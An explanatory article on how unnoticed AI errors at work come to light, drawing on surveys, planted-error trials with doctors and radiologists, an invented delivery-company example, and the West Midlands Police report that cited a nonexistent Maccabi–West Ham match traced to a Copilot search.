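# How people detect and correct unnoticed errors made by AI systems in workplaces

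## What unnoticed AI errors are and how they come to light

People now commonly use artificial intelligence (AI) tools at work to summarise documents, draft reports, write software and help read medical scans. Many of these tools run on large language models, systems that learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG published a survey of workers in 47 countries. Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* puts the number surveyed at more than 32,000. According to the school's *Key findings on AI at work and in education*, 58% of employees used AI at work regularly and on purpose, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of it. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, by Lockey and Gillespie (2025), who co-wrote the survey, reports that 66% of employees who use AI had relied on its output without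 evaluating it.

People can only report mistakes they know about, so the 56% leaves out anyone whose AI error went unnoticed.

An *unnoticed error* is a wrong AI output or action that someone has accepted, used or passed on without anyone recognising it as wrong. If a solicitor sees a wrong date in an AI draft and fixes it before the letter goes out, the error was caught in review and is not an unnoticed error. An unnoticed error also differs from a known limitation, which is a weakness of the tool that its users know about and can plan around. A known limitation can still produce unnoticed errors. For example, everyone in an office may know that a transcription program garbles surnames, but a garbled surname may still end up on a contract because nobody looked at that page.

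### Why these errors are hard to see

Wrong AI text usually reads as well as correct AI text. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people rated answers from several chatbots over three rounds of tasks. The raters often conflated qualities that the study meant to separate, such as correctness, relevance and consistency. As the tasks grew denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. Their job was to judge the answers, so a reader with a deadline and other things to do will probably do no better.

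The security writer Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that a language model's mistakes are harder to anticipate than a person's, because they are scattered more evenly across subjects and are worded as confidently as the rest of its output. Human mistakes cluster at the edge of what someone knows and get worse with tiredness, and the person making them will often admit to being unsure. Institutions have built their checks around these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers, for example, and surgical teams count their instruments. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) examined corrections to newspaper articles and found characteristic types of error that a sub-editor can learn to look for, such as wrong units and Japanese words written with the wrong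 characters.

Their essay, from January 2025, is an argument with examples. They concede that some of the models' failings look quite human, such as giving different answers when a question is reworded. Models have also improved a good deal since then. That makes errors rarer, but it does not obviously make the remaining ones easier to spot, and a reader who has seen fifty good summaries has less reason to doubt the next one.

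Errors also go unnoticed because of the volume of AI output. A tool can draft in a minute what used to take a morning, but a person still needs as long to check it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults about their checking habits. Some of those who did not check said they used AI to be quick and that checking would defeat the purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. A review of older research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people monitor automated systems poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, as they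 do in most offices.

The user may also lack the knowledge needed to check the output, and that gap is often what made the tool attractive. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer about checking, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. A person needs some idea of the right answer to find a result suspicious. Kelley and colleagues also note that users who wait for a suspicious result may skip the check when the output contains only errors that are difficult to spot.

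### One wrong figure, from summary to board paper

In an invented example of such an error, a delivery company with 22 depots tries new routing software at three of them. Its operations team writes a 60-page review, which reports that cancelled deliveries fell by 18% at the three trial depots and by 4% across the company. An analyst asks an AI tool for a one-page summary, and the tool writes that the company's cancelled deliveries fell by 18%, a figure that applies only to the trial depots. If the analyst searches the review for "18%", she will find it, and she may well treat that as confirming the summary.

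She puts the line on a slide. A week later the head of operations and several depot managers see it in a meeting. A finance manager then copies the figure into a board paper and multiplies it by the £2.5 million that cancellations cost the company each year, which gives a saving of £450,000. The true company-wide figure is 4%, which gives a saving of £100,000. On 24 March the board approves the software for all 22 depots.

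| Point | Who could have caught the error | What that person would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| The summary appears | The analyst | The sentence around the figure in the review |
| The line goes onto a slide | The analyst | The same sentence, and a habit of noting page numbers |
| The meeting sees the slide | The head of operations or a depot manager | The monthly cancellation counts they already receive |
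| Finance drafts the board paper | The finance manager | The source of the 18%, which the slide leaves out |
| The board discusses the paper | A board member | A reason to ask where the saving comes from |
| After the decision | A lender or the software supplier | Their own records of the company's deliveries |
| At any time | An internal auditor or a checking program | A routine for tracing figures back to their source |

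The mistake becomes an unnoticed error when the analyst puts it on the slide. Most later readers have less information for checking the figure than she had, because the review stays on her computer when the figure is shared. Correcting the error on 3 March means rewriting one sentence, but by April it means withdrawing a board paper and perhaps reopening a contract.

The *detection delay* is the time between an error and its discovery by someone able to correct it. If a depot manager in the meeting knows that 18% cannot be right but keeps quiet because the head of operations looks pleased, the delay continues, because the only person who has noticed the error is not able to correct it.

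The points in the table fall into four groups, based on who or what finds the error: the user, a colleague who handles the work later, an outsider, or a deliberate audit or automatic check.

Errors come to light fastest when the user catches them, because the user has both the source and the output, and no other work depends on the mistake yet. It is hard to know from surveys how well this works. Three quarters of respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey said they check at least sometimes, which is compatible with the Melbourne finding that two thirds had at some point relied on output they had not evaluated. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports a poll of employed US adults for the résumé-writing company Resume Now, in which 35% said they review AI output rarely or only occasionally before using it. These figures are all self-reported, and none measures how often a check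 finds an error.

Users pass the errors they miss on to colleagues. Researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated material that looks like good work but lacks substance. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, they wrote that it leaves the receiver "to interpret, correct, or redo the work". Colleagues who don't know that AI wrote the text are at a further disadvantage, because they will check it for the mistakes a person would make. More than half of the employees in the Melbourne survey had avoided revealing their use of AI. Such concealment may be becoming less common. Fortune (2026) reported a survey for the software company WalkMe in which the share of US workers who admit to passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% to 32.5% in a year.

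Outsiders, such as customers, opposing lawyers or journalists, often have their own records and a reason to check carefully. They also tend to get involved late, after the organisation has acted on the error and has a reason to defend what it did.

An audit is the only way errors come to light without somebody first becoming suspicious. An auditor might pick ten figures at random from the quarter's board papers and trace each to its source. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff lean too heavily on AI. A program can do some of the checking, but it will also miss errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two AI models acting as reviewers found 12.1% of the errors under an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when the prompt told them to verify. Under the ordinary prompt, the better model caught about 70% of invalid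 statistical claims, and neither caught any reversed trends. Both models were well behind the best by the time the study appeared, so these percentages will become outdated. Iwamoto and colleagues tested the much newer GPT-5.4 on realistic errors of the kind human journalists make, and it reached only 52% on a score that combines the share of wrong words found with the share of alarms that were correct.

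### Errors made and errors found

The *detection rate* is the share of all errors made that the people or checks in place find. It gives a simple relation:

errors found = errors made × detection rate, or F = E × d

Records show only F, the number of errors found. Suppose two teams each log six AI errors in a quarter, but the first detects 60% of its errors and the second detects 10%. The first team had ten errors and missed four, while the second had sixty and missed fifty-four. A low count of found errors may therefore mean good work or poor checking, and it's impossible to tell which from the count alone.

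A rising count can also mean that a team is checking better. If the second team makes as many errors as before but starts catching 30% of them, its log goes from six to eighteen, and a manager who watches only the log will conclude that the team has got worse. Polls of managers call for the same caution. HCAMag's *Workers' AI errors proving costly to employers* reported that 70% of 1,146 US managers had seen at least one AI-related error by someone reporting to them in the past year. The other 30% may run careful teams, or may not be checking for errors.

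Adding more checks raises d less than one might expect. Two checks that each catch half of all errors would together catch three quarters if the second were as likely to catch an error the first had missed as any other error. This isn't true at the delivery company, because the finance manager and the board both work from the analyst's figure. To measure d directly, an organisation needs some errors whose number it already knows. One way to get them is to use a *planted error*, which somebody inserts on purpose to see how many the reviewers catch.

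### Automation bias, blame and tolerance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) illustrates it with the British Post Office, where officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the accounting software was faulty. The software, which was not an AI system, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters.

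The bias produces two kinds of error. An *error of commission* is acting on wrong AI advice, as the analyst does when she copies the 18%. An *error of omission* is missing a problem because the AI did not flag it. The analyst would make one if the summary left out a safety warning on page 40 of the review and she therefore never read that page. Omissions are probably harder to find afterwards, since there is no wrong sentence to point at. Simply taking the tool away is not the remedy, because the tool also prevents errors. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with prescribing software, correct alerts cut prescribing errors by more than half, but when alerts were missing, people overlooked more errors than they did with no software.

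Whether someone who notices the problem speaks up depends a good deal on the workplace. In a *blame culture*, the usual response to an error is to find and punish the person nearest to it. In the delivery company, that person is the analyst, who is also best placed to discover the mistake a week later and has the most to lose by mentioning it.

A *just culture* is a policy that protects people who report honest mistakes but holds people accountable for recklessness or concealment. It would protect the analyst who writes to the finance manager and admits that she misread the summary, but not if she had noticed the error and deleted the source file.

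A *blameless review*, or blameless postmortem, is a written examination of an incident that looks for the conditions that made it possible, without blaming individuals. Here it might record that the slide template has no space for a source and that finance has no access to the operations team's files. The organization can change both conditions regardless of who the analyst is.

*Error tolerance* means treating errors as expected and open to discussion so that they can be corrected. In everyday speech, "tolerance" can also mean indifference, where people put up with errors and leave them uncorrected. Open discussion helps people detect a larger share of errors, and detect them sooner, which makes the error log look worse for a while. Indifference removes the reason to look for errors or report them, so the log shrinks while the errors stay in use. The two can sound alike in a meeting, because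 in both cases people accept that errors happen and nobody is berated, but they differ in whether someone later corrects the affected document, such as a board paper.

Indifference that lasts tends to become a habit. *Normalisation of deviance* is the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because earlier departures caused no visible harm. Suppose the company requires a second person to trace every figure in a board paper. In a busy week nobody does it and no error comes to light, so the check is easier to skip the next time. There may still have been errors, but the people who might have seen them have stopped tracing the figures.

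## Doctors checking AI advice that contains planted errors

Nobody at the delivery company traced the 18% back to the review, so that example doesn't show how many errors people catch when they do check. Two recent experiments tested this by planting errors in AI advice given to doctors, who know their subject and are practiced at doubting first impressions.

### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

*NEJM AI* published the first experiment, a randomised trial, in 2026. Qazi, Ali and colleagues had set out the protocol in advance in *Trust or Verify?* (2025). According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the team recruited 44 doctors from medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

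Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, the researchers offered a recommendation from GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI has since replaced. The doctors could consult or ignore it, and could also use their usual reference sources. Half received sound recommendations for all six cases. For the other 22, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes these errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

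Three other doctors then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence cited for and against each one, and the next steps proposed. Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (confidence interval 10.0 to 26.6).

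These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three clean cases, the doctors with flawed advice got the other three right about 62% of the time, against 90.5% for the control group. On that rough estimate, most doctors still reached the correct diagnosis when the AI's was wrong, though some had probably never looked at the AI's diagnosis. Scores in the flawed-advice group were also more spread out (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7), which would fit with the errors making some answers much worse and not affecting others.

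The trial was small and the patients were fictitious. Half of the advice in the second group was wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and a doctor who notices one bad recommendation has a reason to distrust the next. The high error rate may therefore have made the doctors more careful than they would be at work. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show that doctors with a partly wrong assistant do worse than doctors with none. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the model's age matters less here because the researchers wrote the mistakes themselves, and the result is mainly about whether doctors catch a mistake in the advice they are given.

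### Drafted replies to patients

The second experiment measured detection more directly. Many patients in the United States write to their doctors through a secure website called a patient portal. More than 100 health systems use AI to help staff answer these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply, which the doctor is supposed to correct before sending.

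Biro and colleagues simulated this task in a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics reports that one draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood, as a stomach bug.

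Biro and colleagues checked whether the doctors' edits had removed each error before the message was sent. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and the average doctor missed 66.6% of the four. One doctor corrected all four. Only five noticed the problem in the message about the child. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

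With only 20 participants, 13 misses are compatible with a true miss rate between 43% and 82% (by Wilson's formula). Four errors are also too few to show which kinds doctors find hardest to catch. Because every doctor worked from AI drafts, the study doesn't measure how often they would have overlooked the blood clot when writing the reply themselves, as some surely would have.

Doctors may behave differently when a real patient is waiting. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. In the simulation, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without changing a word. But many studies of these pilots measure "edit distance", the amount of text that differs between the draft and the message sent. This doesn't show whether doctors corrected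 the errors, because a doctor can rewrite the greeting and leave the wrong vaccination advice.

### How reviewers miss an error

Reviewers often judge whether a text is plausible when they need to know whether it is true. The draft about the child gave generic advice on stomach viruses. Such advice can be entirely true, so a doctor could read it twice and find no sentence to correct. To notice the error, the doctor has to go back to the parent's message and consider what else the symptoms could mean. Biro and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that a plausible answer from the AI keeps doctors from seeing alternative diagnoses. The people who rated chatbot answers for Oliveira and colleagues had similar difficulty with dense, well-formed text, but they did not have these doctors' expertise.

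Reviewers also anchor on the AI's draft, meaning they start from its answer and adjust too little. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating on the standard scale for breast imaging, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

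Although these radiologists had the images in front of them and were trained to read them, most of the beginners still followed the AI's wrong suggestions. Experienced radiologists did so much less often. According to the review, the percentages should not be applied to ordinary practice because the AI product was fictitious and was wrong unusually often.

Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged and 13 to 15 failed to fix it, so at least four must have edited each draft without correcting its error. Some may have tried to correct the error but not gone far enough. Others probably worked on wording and tone, which a person can improve without opening the patient's record. This kind of editing feels like a review, so a doctor who has done it has less reason to look again.

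All of this gets worse as the tool gets better, at least per error. Fourteen of the 18 drafts were fine, and Biro and colleagues think that this may have dulled the doctors' attention to the other four. An older review of automation research, by Lyell and Coiera, found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool's errors fall from 100 a month to 20 while the detection rate falls from 50% to 20%. Missed errors drop from 50 to 16, so the better tool is still worth having, but its users now overlook four errors in five. (A later section takes up how checking declines over months of use.)

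### Evidence that experts resist wrong advice

The results so far are discouraging, but some researchers think experiments exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of AI tools that give reasons for their recommendations. Nine had found automation bias and four had not. Five of the nine had recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more had given people with relevant training tasks unlike their work. Only three combined experts with realistic tasks, and these found much weaker evidence. The four studies that found no automation bias all gave experts tasks that fitted their jobs.

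The counts don't quite add up, because five, two and three make ten. The pattern is still clear enough, and it is sensible to explain it by pay, since someone who earns a few cents per answer has little reason to question the AI's advice. But that doesn't explain the results for the radiologists or Biro's primary care doctors. They were experts doing something close to their daily work, although no patient could be harmed in those experiments.

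*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot called PreA in real clinics. To check whether doctors were copying PreA's assessments into their own notes, the researchers trained a classifier to tell notes written with its help from those written without it. The classifier did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about whether doctors accept errors, because the researchers planted none and accepting a rare wrong assessment would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes. Copying is also hard to detect if the chatbot mostly agrees with the doctors.

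A study from outside medicine separates resisting wrong advice from accepting right advice, which the medical trials mix together. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had taken an identical test earlier. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft for a few seconds and decided from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The main analysis uses only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could confirm the right answer by comparing the picture with a guide.

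| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of wrong-advice rounds only (model estimate) | 8.3% (95% interval 4.4–12.1) | 18.2% (95% interval 15.0–21.3) |

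The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, but they were no more likely to accept correct advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in about eleven rounds for every one in which they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that some of these rejections may reflect cadets' confidence in their first answers more than distrust of AI.

The study can't establish that the cadets' training, which includes courses on working with AI, explains the gap between them and the public. The cadets were already much better at the task. The gap remains after adjusting for this and for age, sex and attitudes to AI, but people who choose a military academy differ from other students in ways that surveys can't capture. The cadets also took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar to most people. The test covers only errors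 of commission, whereas most of the doctors in Biro's study made an error of omission when they missed the blood clot.

Rejecting good advice also hurts diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), doctors with access to a language model did hardly better than doctors without one. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A remedy for automation bias should therefore make people doubt wrong answers more than right ones, rather than just make them more suspicious of all advice.

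### Training and warnings

Organisations try training first, but there is little evidence that it works. All the doctors in the ChatGPT trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI, including how to evaluate its output, and wrong advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. Their scores might have fallen further without the course, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. The West Point result is encouraging, with the reservations above. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that there has been little empirical evaluation of automation bias in such early training. The exercise used a lecture and a web application with a chatbot, which needs far fewer resources than a 20-hour course. In a hospital with 100 doctors, that course would take 2,000 hours of their time, and no one has yet shown that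 it raises the detection rate.

General warnings such as "AI can make mistakes" are easy to add, but they apply equally to right and wrong outputs, so a reader who takes one seriously still doesn't know where to look for errors. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on what people do after seeing a tool fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

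People lower their trust when they see errors, but only by a little. Somebody who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had just seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 20 cents less in the last group than in the first (this ignores the participant's own part in writing the prompt). Whether the failures came on simple or complicated diagrams also made no significant difference. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not whether people became better at spotting bad diagrams. A warning that works the same way would reduce reliance on good output as well as bad.

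Labels describing how well a system has been tested are a little more specific. In the aircraft experiment, some recommendations came from an adviser described as extensively tested and others from one described as still in testing. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often in response to the well-tested adviser (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between the two. But even the cadets were only adjusting their trust in the adviser, and the label didn't help them judge any particular picture.

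Warnings about a particular answer look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the researchers' earlier design with 72 doctors who had AI training and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Both groups saw errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light accuracy rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models, each from a different family. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

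If the two trials are comparable, this benefit is about half the size of the drop in doctors' scores that the errors caused in the first trial. The interval includes a very small benefit, and the study is a preprint. The design also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. A green light may have raised scores partly by making doctors more willing to use correct advice, which would be welcome but isn't error detection.

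A planted error may also be easy for the other models to catch, because the researchers inserted it on purpose and models that had no part in making it could well disagree. When a model makes a mistake on its own, the cause may be a gap in the medical literature or a misleading description of the case. The other models may then make the same mistake and show green, which would give the doctor even less reason to look. Running three more models on every case is inexpensive by medical standards. False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem, since each one takes up a doctor's time and makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

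### Explanations

Ziadeh and Knoche found contradictory evidence on whether an AI tool's explanations help people spot its bad answers. In some studies, people spent longer considering a recommendation when the tool also showed them evidence against it, but in others the extra material only added to their workload. Documents describing a model's training data and known weaknesses reduced automation bias in one study and had no effect in others. Overloaded users tend either to accept whatever the tool recommends or to stop using it.

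Part of the difficulty is that a language model's explanation is also generated text, and a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis may make it seem more plausible. Kahn and colleagues, summarising other research, report that the most effective designs push users to verify the output independently, whereas simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Ziadeh and Knoche add that people working with text or images can often judge a recommendation by looking at the passage or part of the image it refers to. For the analyst in the delivery company, a link to the paragraph containing the 18% figure would have been more useful than an explanation of how the tool had chosen it.

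A link can show a doctor what the tool used but not what it left out. No reference in the stomach-virus reply would have led a doctor to the symptoms that the draft had ignored. Ziadeh and Knoche also warn that tired users may look only at the parts of an image or text that the AI has highlighted. Explanations with checkable references probably help users detect wrong statements, though following the references takes effort, and do little to help them notice omissions.

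### Deciding first, and taking more time

If the draft acts as an anchor, doctors could counter this by forming a view before reading it. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude from several studies that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation first. People who form their own hypothesis before consulting the AI can use it more appropriately and decide more accurately. Forming a view first would also help doctors catch omissions, since a doctor who has already thought of ketoacidosis will notice that it is missing from the draft.

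Forming an opinion before hearing an AI's advice seems to give people little protection against its errors if they lack the knowledge to back that opinion up. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, had 81 people without medical training choose a diagnosis for short descriptions of symptoms and then listen to an AI recommendation. Participants changed their minds 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted their choice and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. The researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so it's unknown how many of these changes were mistakes. Laypeople may also be right to defer to a system that has more medical information than they do.

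The 1.2% points to a different problem: when the person and the AI make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a study of pathologists estimating the percentage of tumour in a sample, in which an AI recommendation that matched a wrong estimate reinforced it. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can't catch these shared errors, and it may make people surer of them.

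There is some evidence that more time also helps. In another experiment that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe, people who had 25 seconds for a decision disagreed with wrong AI predictions more often than people who had 10. Among the pathologists, however, time pressure weakened the false confirmation. The doctors in the ChatGPT trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, which is generous for a written case, and the wrong advice still misled many of them. Extra time only helps if people use it to check the source, and they tend to spend it where they already see a conflict. Röthlingshöfer's participants took longer to decide after the AI contradicted them than after it agreed.

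Both remedies use up the time that the AI was meant to save. For portal messages, that saving is already small. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts it at about 20 seconds per message and cautions that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may offset it. Dealing with the errors can also take doctors time, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 real conversations between patients and their primary care doctors.

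At the NYU rate, a doctor who answers 30 messages a day saves ten minutes by using the drafts. If forming an opinion first and rereading the patient's message add 40 seconds per message, the doctor spends ten minutes more each day than they would without the tool. A practice could ask for the slower method only when a patient reports a new symptom, and use a lighter check for repeat prescription requests. That would have covered the blood clot and the sick child, but would probably have missed the misspelled medicine.

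## False claims in a police report and a consultancy report

The doctors in those experiments had minutes for each case, and the researchers knew where the errors were. Outside experiments, people can pass a document around for weeks without anyone knowing it contains an error.

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without Maccabi's supporters present. Three weeks earlier the city council's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety at sports grounds, had decided to give them no tickets, largely on the advice of West Midlands Police. In a report to the group, the police stated that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place.

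### How the match got into the report

Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, traced the claim in a letter to MPs on 15 January. On 5 September 2025, the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The manager emailed the results that day to the silver commander, the officer who plans how to police an event. The silver commander noted the match in his plan, and on 17 September the manager mentioned it at the first meeting of the gold group, which sets the overall strategy. The silver commander then included it in his report to the panel, dated 23 October.

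In September the force still hoped to admit Maccabi's fans. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed for the government how the force had used intelligence. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) found that the force changed its mind after a video call with Dutch police on 1 October about the violence around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Officers briefed the panel on 7 October, and two days later its chair asked them for a clearer rationale. The gold commander replied on 10 October in a letter containing several false statements about Amsterdam. On 16 October the panel decided on the ban. Public criticism led the panel to meet again on 24 October to reconsider, and the silver commander wrote his report for that meeting.

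By then, the silver commander, a gold meeting and whoever approved the report at the most senior level of the force had all failed to notice the false match. Cooke found that some of the report's material hadn't gone through the force's intelligence structure, the check most likely to have caught the error, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The panel didn't catch the error either. MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, which oversees policing, later criticised the panel for not challenging the police evidence enough.

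Any of these people could have looked up the fixture in a minute, without special knowledge. But each reader after the first got the claim from a colleague, much as the managers at the delivery company got the 18% from a slide. A claim about a match that gives the opponent, competition and date also looks as if somebody has already checked it.

Outsiders checked the police report. The Sunday Times obtained it and, on 23 November, published the Dutch police's response that they did not recognise parts of it. The earliest challenge to the claim about the West Ham match recorded in the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) was on 1 December, when MPs questioned Guildford in person. That was 87 days after the Copilot search and 25 days after the game in Birmingham.

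### Three explanations in six weeks

On 1 December Guildford told the committee that the match came from "social media scraping", meaning the bulk collection of posts, and denied that anyone had used AI to find it. On 6 January he said that the force had established what happened, that it did not use AI and that the information came from a Google search. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* adds that, by his account, an officer had searched the football intelligence systems, found nothing and then "basically Googled". Paul Kohler, an MP on the committee, said in Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026) that he had asked Guildford about AI both times and that Guildford had denied its use.

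Guildford learned about Copilot on 9 January and wrote to the committee on 12 January to correct his evidence and apologise. In a passage quoted by the Spectator's columnist Steerpike, he said that his staff had told him about a Google search and that he had honestly believed them. The committee accepted that he hadn't misled it on purpose, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". It found that people in the force had disclosed the use of AI by 6 January, the day he denied it for the second time.

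So MPs knew for six weeks that the match was fictitious before they learned where it came from. One reason is that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, and nobody initially told Guildford or his assistant chief constable about it. Admitting to the search would also have meant admitting to breaking a rule (a later section covers the evidence on why staff conceal AI use). The rule may also have misled the leadership, because Guildford said "We do not use AI" to describe what staff had done, when it was only accurate about what the force permitted.

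The Google explanation was also partly true. According to Guildford's later letter, the force's football officer had run a Google search and the manager had run a Copilot search. Somebody preparing a note for the chief constable could have found the Google search and stopped there. To get the right answer, they needed to check which search had produced the West Ham claim.

An outside inspection settled the matter. Cooke's team interviewed 20 people, including Guildford. He told them that the force hadn't used AI to prepare the report, but another interviewee said that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for something a model has made up. Guildford said that he learned this while the force was responding to the inspection.

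A one-line record would have shown where the claim came from on the day MPs first asked. It might have read: "5 September 2025, intelligence manager, Copilot, last Maccabi match in the UK, answer West Ham 9 November 2023, confirmed against: nothing." The record only works if it stays with the claim as it moves from an email to a plan to a report. The last entry is the most useful, because the silver commander would have seen from it in September that nobody had confirmed the match.

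However, people who use a tool against the rules are unlikely to log it. The force could search its own computers for signs of AI use, but that wouldn't cover a personal phone. A simpler rule is to require a source for every factual claim, whatever tool the author used. The claim about the West Ham match had no source, so the author would have had to leave it out or look for one.

Because of poor record-keeping, the use of AI went unnoticed and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said. The officer who spoke to them took handwritten notes on 1 October, typed them into an email on 9 October and threw the originals away. Nobody had recorded the call. The Copilot search was easier to reconstruct once people knew about it, because the manager had emailed the results the same day.

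### The other inaccuracies

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October, and the West Ham match is only one of them.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200; they had mentioned 5,000 for a different match, in Paris |
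| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on a driver; people also damaged taxis |
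| They threw members of the public into the river | A pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

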